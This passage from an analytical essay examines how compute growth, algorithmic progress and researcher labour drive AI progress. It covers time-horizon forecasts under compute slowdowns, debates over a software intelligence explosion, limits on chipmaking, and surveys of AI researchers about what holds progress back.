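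Cotra's price assumption has held up well: GPUs sold between 2006 and 2021 improved at almost exactly that rate. But she underestimated growth in spending and algorithmic progress. The cost of the largest training runs has risen about 2.4-fold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold she assumed. In her scenario based on a human lifetime, the compute requirement halved every 3.5 years, whereas Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient every year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, cites a similar finding that Cotra underestimated the growth of effective compute. In 2022, she moved her median date for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 and gave a 15% chance of TAI by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

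Assumptions about new kinds of devices had little effect on these dates. Cotra assumed prices could fall until a dollar bought 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.5 million times as much as in 2025, mainly because she thought technologies such as optical computing might make that possible. At her rate of improvement, hardware would take over fifty years to reach that limit. By 2040 it would need to be only 64 times cheaper than in 2025, which ordinary silicon might achieve.

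Newer models estimate the compute requirement from AI's past performance. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker also start from time horizons, and they examine what happens when compute grows more slowly.

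### How compute growth becomes horizon growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, A is algorithmic efficiency, C is training compute, and F is some smooth function. The horizon therefore depends only on effective compute. The second equation gives the speed at which algorithms improve:

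dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute researchers use for experiments, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Because β is greater than zero, each further percentage gain in efficiency is harder to find than the last.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiments multiply faster than ideas get harder to find, A grows faster, which makes the next ideas harder and slows its growth again. The growth rate settles where the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same pace:

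growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Whitfill and his colleagues calculate that at present rates this adjustment takes months, so they ignore it. Now let ε be the percentage gain in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training and experiments each take a fixed share of research compute, both grow at the same rate, and

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly steady rates, so ε must have been roughly constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

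Whitfill and his colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ ÷ β at OpenAI. Together these give a multiplier of 0.89. If compute grows 4.2-fold a year, its growth rate on a natural-log scale is 1.44, and the horizon's is 1.27. The horizon would then double every 6.5 months, close to the observed seven months.

The model leaves out researchers. In an appendix, Whitfill and his colleagues add only human researchers, whose number grows 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. With the same figures, effective research labour would have to grow about sevenfold a year to offset the whole slowdown. No company can hire that fast, but one that used AI systems as researchers might reach that rate.

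### The check on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, AI systems trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when horizon and compute are both plotted on logarithmic scales. Systems that share a different set of algorithms should fall on a parallel line. Whitfill and his colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. They inferred most of the horizons from scores on standard tests. They also measured Llama's directly, though less carefully than usual.

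A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, across about four orders of magnitude of compute. With a slope of 0.454, ten times the compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The gains shrank for the largest models, perhaps because Meta trained all sizes of Llama on the same amount of text, which left the largest short of data. Adjusting for this raised the share of variation explained to 95%, but the gains still shrank somewhat.

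The check supports the assumption about training compute, but it doesn't test the more disputed assumption, that new algorithms come from experimental compute, because the algorithms within each family are the same. Whitfill and his colleagues also accept that two families are not decisive. Both date from 2024 and could handle only short tasks, while the forecasts concern tasks that take people weeks.

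### Forecasts with slower growth

Whitfill and his colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025. Compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 in these forecasts, then slows. If the old trend continued, AI would complete one-month tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would reach that success rate in 2033, and it would reach 80% seven years later than on the old trend.

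A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a milestone due a year later arrives one year late, and one due in 2035 arrives seven years late. The delays grow if larger models also bring diminishing returns, as the Llama and Qwen results hint. AI would then reach 50% success on one-week tasks seven years late instead of two.

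The whole slowdown in this forecast comes from OpenAI's budget, because the computing power a dollar buys keeps growing at its old rate. But the same formula can show what would happen if hardware stalled. The table starts from a seven-month doubling time and uses the growth rates given earlier for budgets and prices.

| Budgets | Hardware | Compute growth per year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
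| Grow as before | Improves as before | 4.2-fold | 7 months |
| Grow 2.4-fold a year | Stops getting cheaper | 2.4-fold | 11 to 12 months |
| Stop growing | Gets 1.35 times cheaper a year | 1.35-fold | Almost 3 years |

While budgets are growing quickly, it would be a serious but limited setback if hardware price-performance stopped improving completely. Once budgets stop growing, cheaper hardware becomes the only source of extra compute, so doubling its rate of improvement would double the speed of AI progress. If the model is right, better chips and materials will matter much more once the spending boom ends.

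### Time horizons since 2024

OpenAI's plans have grown since the forecast. Whitfill and his colleagues used a report in The Information that described a $350 billion computing bill. In November 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The two figures cover different periods and kinds of spending, and OpenAI has since dropped at least one large project, but a slowdown in 2028 now looks less certain. Each year that the slowdown is postponed would shorten the delays it causes.

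Time horizons have also lengthened faster than the model's starting trend. METR, the research organisation that measures them, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). In March it corrected an assumption, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, but that is much less than one doubling and would change the 89 days only slightly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the horizon at 80% success. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, a length the best models had reached by spring 2026.

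If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, compute must have sped up as well:

| Horizon doubles every | Compute growth that the model requires |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 4.2-fold a year |
| 4.2 months | 11-fold a year |
| 89 days | About 31-fold a year |

Public figures show computing capacity growing much more slowly than 11-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year. A company could increase its research compute faster by moving chips from serving customers to research, but not for long. If total compute grew fourfold a year, research compute could grow 11-fold a year for two years only if it began at less than 14% of the total, but Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 already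 went to experiments.

The figures for individual training runs are too poor to settle the question. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth from 2022 to 2024 as 1.5- to 11.8-fold a year, and Cunningham and colleagues say data since 2024 are scarce. Developers may also have moved compute from experiments to final training runs.

Still, the most likely explanation is that software improved faster than compute alone would predict. Developers learned to train models to reason at length, and AI systems began to help with research. If reasoning was a one-time gain, progress may return to its old relationship with compute. If AI assistance is the cause, the model omits a factor that is growing in importance. In either case, seven years is a poor central forecast of the delay, though it is a reasonable estimate if software improvements could not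 make up for the slowdown.

The effect of slower hardware growth on AI timelines is hard to judge from past trends because of when the slowdown would come. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a 170-day doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete, which put one-month tasks at 80% success about four years away. Compute growth would probably start to slow near the end of that period, but AI able to do such tasks might speed up AI research substantially.

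### How well researchers can replace compute

Some people expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without any new chips. Others think a shortage of compute for experiments would hold it back. The disagreement is largely about the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use 2^σ times as much compute per researcher, or four times as much if σ is 2 and about 1.4 times as much if σ is 0.5. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

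In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became far cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate was 2.58, which implies that compute and labour are strong substitutes.

The second version of their model assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest model. Because models have grown so quickly, each such experiment has become more expensive, even relative to wages. The estimate of σ then falls to −0.10. In the theory σ cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would make the inputs perfect complements, so extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

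The first result would allow a software-only explosion if the returns to research were high enough. The second would rule it out unless ideas got easier to find as algorithms improved. In that case human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. The data consist of only 27 observations, one for each company in each year, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments a company could run is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes it constant throughout their data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research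 and development compute in 2024, which would make research compute nine times training compute.

The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just inside the range for complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they ran.

### Davidson's case for software

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a research organisation, thinks that compute would slow an explosion only in its late stages. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he uses the standard formula

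speed of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and both inputs start at 1. When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour increases. Unlimited labour therefore leaves a maximum speed of ½^(1/ρ), which depends heavily on ρ.

| ρ | σ | Maximum speed with unlimited AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | Twice the present speed |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 6 times |
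| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | No maximum |

Sceptics at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing that put σ at 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could work only about six times as fast as today's, and progress would slow again as ideas became harder to find.

Davidson replies that such studies compare factories whose ratio of labour to equipment differs by about a factor of two, while an explosion would increase labour by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that raising every employee to the level of the best would make progress six times as fast. He thinks superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early and learn more from small ones,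 so he finds a maximum speed below 10 times the current pace implausible. His best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0.

Davidson also argues that more efficient algorithms let experiments run on less compute, so a company could run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can object that only near-frontier experiments count, but he points out that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past decade, even though the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen. That number fell because training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

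This is his best evidence because it comes from AI research itself, but it is weaker than it looks. Companies also hired many more researchers and ran many more small experiments over the same decade, and either change could have hidden the effect. The maximum speeds also depend on the formula's equal weights, and nobody has measured the weight of compute well. With ρ at −0.4, a compute weight of 0.3 raises the maximum from 6 to 20, while a weight of 0.7 lowers it to 2.4.

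Davidson gives a 10 to 40% chance that AI systems will increase effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. That is almost five years of progress at the recent rate of about tenfold a year. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years' progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. These estimates are judgements informed by a model, and Davidson describes his own estimate as very tentative.

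### Measuring the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues use a test that doesn't require knowing σ. They ask whether, with compute and staff held fixed, an improvement in AI today speeds up research enough to produce another improvement at least as large. If it does, progress accelerates by itself, though a shortage could still stop it later.

They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. From past models, they estimate that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points. They also estimate that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if each 0.065-point gain adds at least 1% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

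Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released when AI's benefit to engineers was still doubtful, to Claude Opus 4.8. This would imply that productivity rose by about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The true rate is probably lower, because they think the fourfold figure is probably too high and because speeding up engineering does not speed up all research equally.

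Even with a loop this weak, AI assistance would more than double the effect of each new chip or researcher. On these figures, a 1% gain leads to a further 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, adding up to about 2.3%. Progress would still fade if the supply of both chips and researchers stopped growing. This amplification could help explain why time horizons have lengthened so quickly without a matching rise in compute growth.

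The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research may be getting stronger. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model and found limits. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of computing per run, while people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% gain.

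Cunningham and colleagues also consider the finding that many past innovations work best at large scale. This might mean that better algorithms will always need more compute, or that researchers found such methods because they had ever larger computers to use them on. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would have a reason to look for methods that suit small training runs, but nobody knows how many exist.

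More theory is unlikely to settle this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models when AI can replace human researchers but leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give randomly chosen teams extra researchers or extra compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would work with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

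### Whether AI could speed up chipmaking

AI could also increase the supply of compute. Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought describe two ways this could feed back into AI progress. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI researchers, who design still better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more factories and equipment, which produce more chips.

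The chip-technology loop could start sooner, because a better design gets more computing from the same wafers without a new factory. By Dally's figures, most of the past improvement in Nvidia's chips came from design. But manufacturing a finished design still takes months, and engineers then have to test the chips, so this loop cannot run as quickly as one that only changes software.

Production is harder to speed up. ASML is the only company that makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, and it ships roughly fifty a year. Each takes months to assemble and months more to install and adjust, and ASML depends on specialised suppliers who would also have to expand. Chip factories take years to build. AI could help with planning, staff training and finding defects, but concrete would still need time to harden. Engineers would still have to run trial wafers through thousands of steps whose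 interactions nobody can fully simulate, so better analysis would not remove the wait for results. If a factory takes three years to build and AI saves one year of planning and analysis, construction is only 1.5 times as fast.

Manufacturers could build more factories at the same time, and AI might give them the money and confidence to do so. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop in which better AI earns more revenue, which buys more compute. They assume that investment in compute rises in proportion to income. That may be reasonable over a decade, but during the shortages of 2026 extra money did not always buy more components.

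These delays limit how much AI-driven chipmaking could contribute to a sudden acceleration. The kind of explosion Davidson describes would end in less than a year, before a factory begun at the same time could open. If a lack of compute stopped the software loop early, AI progress would depend on the chip loops and be limited by how fast manufacturers could install equipment and open new factories.

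## What AI researchers say limits progress

Forecasting models differ on how well researchers can substitute for compute. Since 2012, survey teams have taken the simpler approach of asking researchers what holds them back. The answers depend heavily on the question and on who answers it.

### Half as much of each input

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an October 2023 survey by AI Impacts of people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Of those contacted, 15% took part, a total of 2,778 people. In one question, respondents estimated how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of an input had been available. The five inputs covered were researcher effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms.

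On average, the researchers thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed AI the most. Halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least, with data and funding in between. The averages were fairly close, and Grace and colleagues think this is evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant cause of progress.

The comparison was uneven because, for computing, "half" meant that costs fell about half as far on a logarithmic scale. If the cost of an operation fell 16-fold in a decade, roughly the rate that Epoch AI measured for GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, half as far would be a fourfold fall. Computing would then be four times as expensive as it really was, whereas halving the number of researchers is only a twofold cut. Computing may have come first partly because respondents imagined a larger cut to it.

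By contrast, the growth rates given earlier imply that halving algorithmic progress would cut the growth of effective compute by about 22%, while halving the fall in computing costs would cut it by about 11%. Respondents may have been thinking of effects that this calculation leaves out, such as cheap computing making it easier to search for better algorithms. Some may also have misunderstood the question, since surprisingly many answered 0%, meaning that the cut would have made no difference, or 100%, meaning that AI would not have progressed at all.

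Wording strongly affects the answers in these surveys. AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2098. If such a small change in wording can move a forecast by 56 years, it could easily change the ranking of five inputs with similar scores.

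*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019), an older survey, asked experts how unlimited computing would affect the rate of AI progress, and 51.2% said the rate would at least double. The paper describes this as a consensus that compute helps. But nearly half expected less than a doubling, so they must have thought that something else would soon limit progress.

### Compute or talent

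In mid-2022, Georgetown University's CSET asked AI researchers in the United States what limited their own work, and published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same survey, which drew 410 complete and 123 partial responses. Of those who completed it, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

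Respondents rated how important different resources had been to their most significant recent project. Specialised knowledge, talent or skills were very or extremely important to 90% of them, large amounts of compute to 52%, and unique data to 51%. If their budget doubled, 52% said they would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers, and about a fifth said they would first buy compute. They had also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute.

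Still, 76% of the researchers had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason.

Academic and industry researchers differed less than many people expected. Academics spent less on compute, but they reported using about as many GPU-hours for their most demanding project and were about as worried about future access. They were more likely to say that their compute needs had outgrown their supply. The similarity in GPU-hours may be misleading, because an old or cheap processor does much less computing in an hour than a new one.

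Respondents also judged what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. The table shows the share who strongly agreed that each factor mattered.

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% |
| More researchers | 32% | 35% |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% |

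These researchers thought that compute had mattered most so far and that algorithms would matter most in future. Many of them design algorithms for a living. *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the survey by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, notes that CSET itself warned of self-interest and self-importance in these answers.

The survey is now badly out of date as a guide to the leading companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT about five months after CSET sent out most of the questionnaires. The compute used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year, or 64- to 125-fold over the next three years. The survey's highest band for compute use began at just over 500,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 processors uses in about ten days.

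Even in 2022, the heaviest users of compute were the most worried about getting enough. CSET concluded that compute is not an all-purpose way to promote AI progress, which fairly reflects what the average researcher said. In an article for The Hill, Musser, the report's lead author, urged policymakers to consider the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models". That is sensible advice for funding universities, but most recent progress towards advanced AI has come from language models, so the anomalous cases matter more here than the average.

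### Whether current methods are enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran a survey for a report on the future of AI research. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% of the 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies. Their doubts about scaling might seem to support the case for a hardware breakthrough.

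TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* overstates the result, because someone could believe that scaling is necessary but not enough. The answers also don't show what respondents thought was missing, which could be a new learning method, a different kind of data or a new type of chip.

A newer but smaller survey has the same ambiguity. In October 2026 the website Cybernews questioned 103 people who had published or contributed to AI papers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 69.6% thought superintelligence would require a breakthrough. With so few respondents, the 52.4% figure has a margin of error of about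 ten points either way. The definition of AGI was also loose enough that 22.3% said it already existed.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven at leading AI companies and four who had left them. The interviewers asked what might stop AI systems from taking over AI research and rapidly improving themselves. Interviewees mentioned compute as a limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Some regarded compute as an engineering problem that companies could solve by building more, which makes it a capacity constraint. Others thought physical limits might prevent explosive growth, which is closer to the ceiling version of the hardware claim.

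Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected AI to find the ideas harder. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often thought it needed conceptual breakthroughs. To explain the difference, company researchers said they had seen from the inside how earlier objections failed, but also that strong believers often leave academia to join the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random, and only 25 of the 182 people they invited took part, so the counts are weak evidence about the field as a whole.

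### Sutskever and LeCun on ideas

Ilya Sutskever, who helped create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, is the best-known advocate of the view that a lack of new ideas now limits AI progress. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. Companies saw scaling as a safe investment because they knew that more compute and data would give a better model. But the supply of text for pretraining is finite, and he doubted that 100 times the scale would transform what AI can do. He expected current methods to keep improving for some time without reaching the kind of AI he has in mind.

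He thinks AI models lack the ability to generalise. A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours of practice, whereas AI models need enormous numbers of examples and still make mistakes that no competent person would. He also argued that testing an idea takes some compute but not the world's largest cluster, and pointed out that AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. Barnett's catalogue supports him on the Transformer, but it also shows that the compute used to develop a typical innovation has been rising 2.5-fold a year.

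Sutskever has a stake in being right because he now runs Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has far less to spend than OpenAI or Google. If success depends on having the largest cluster, his company will probably lose. He says its rivals use much of their compute to serve customers, so the gap in compute for research is smaller than it looks.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks that language models are the wrong design for human-level AI. One of his arguments compares what a child sees with what a model reads. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, the child has taken in

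16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

which is about as much data as a leading language model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. The child learns how objects move and what people want, while the model mostly learns what people have written down. LeCun therefore wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting what will happen next in abstract terms, without trying to predict every pixel.

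The comparison shows that text is not the only large source of data. It does not show that a model trained on text must fail, because a page of text holds much more knowledge per byte than a view of a wall. LeCun also has a commercial interest, since he left Meta in 2025 to found a company that develops the alternative. Although he is dismissive of language models, he wrote in a 2019 paper on chips for deep learning that the available hardware limits which ideas researchers imagine and pursue. Hooker made a similar argument a year later.

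### Leaders who say they are short of compute

Executives at the largest AI companies, by contrast, say they are short of chips. Altman and Brockman both described shortages at OpenAI while they were helping to raise money for data centres, and it is much easier to ask investors to fix a shortage of chips than a shortage of ideas. Chinese executives who report the same problem also have an interest in doing so, because they want export controls lifted.

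How the companies use their compute is more convincing evidence than what they say about it. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments, not final training runs. Since compute is the company's scarcest resource, this suggests that its researchers still had ideas worth testing.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that developers must push the scaling of current systems as far as it will go, but that AGI would probably also need one or two more big breakthroughs, by which he meant breakthroughs in AI methods rather than devices. Google designs its own AI chips and rents out computing power, so it stands to gain if scaling continues.

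### What researchers are in a position to know

Researchers know what delays their next experiment, but that may not be what limits progress across the field. A laboratory that is short of talent can solve its problem by hiring from a rival, but this adds no researchers to the field. Likewise, a company that outbids another for chips gets more compute without increasing the field's total. The 52% of CSET's respondents who said they would spend extra money on people were describing the best use of one team's budget, at a time when each of them could buy more compute without affecting the price.

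Researchers also choose projects that fit the compute they have. One of CSET's respondents wanted more compute but explained, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". Someone who does this for years will rarely report that a lack of compute stopped a project, even if it shaped their career. Surveys therefore probably understate how much hardware shapes research. Samples drawn from published papers have a similar bias, since AI Impacts believes they include too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less.

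Few AI researchers are experts on semiconductors, and they have little special knowledge of whether a lack of new materials is holding AI back. They notice the price of computing and how long they wait for it, but they can't tell from these whether the cause is a missing material, a full factory or Nvidia's profit margin. Dettmers, who works closer to the hardware than most, expects chips to stop improving, but other specialists dispute his reasoning. Engineers at chipmakers would be better placed to say whether materials are the problem, but many of them work for companies that, like Beckmann's, would profit if the answer were yes.
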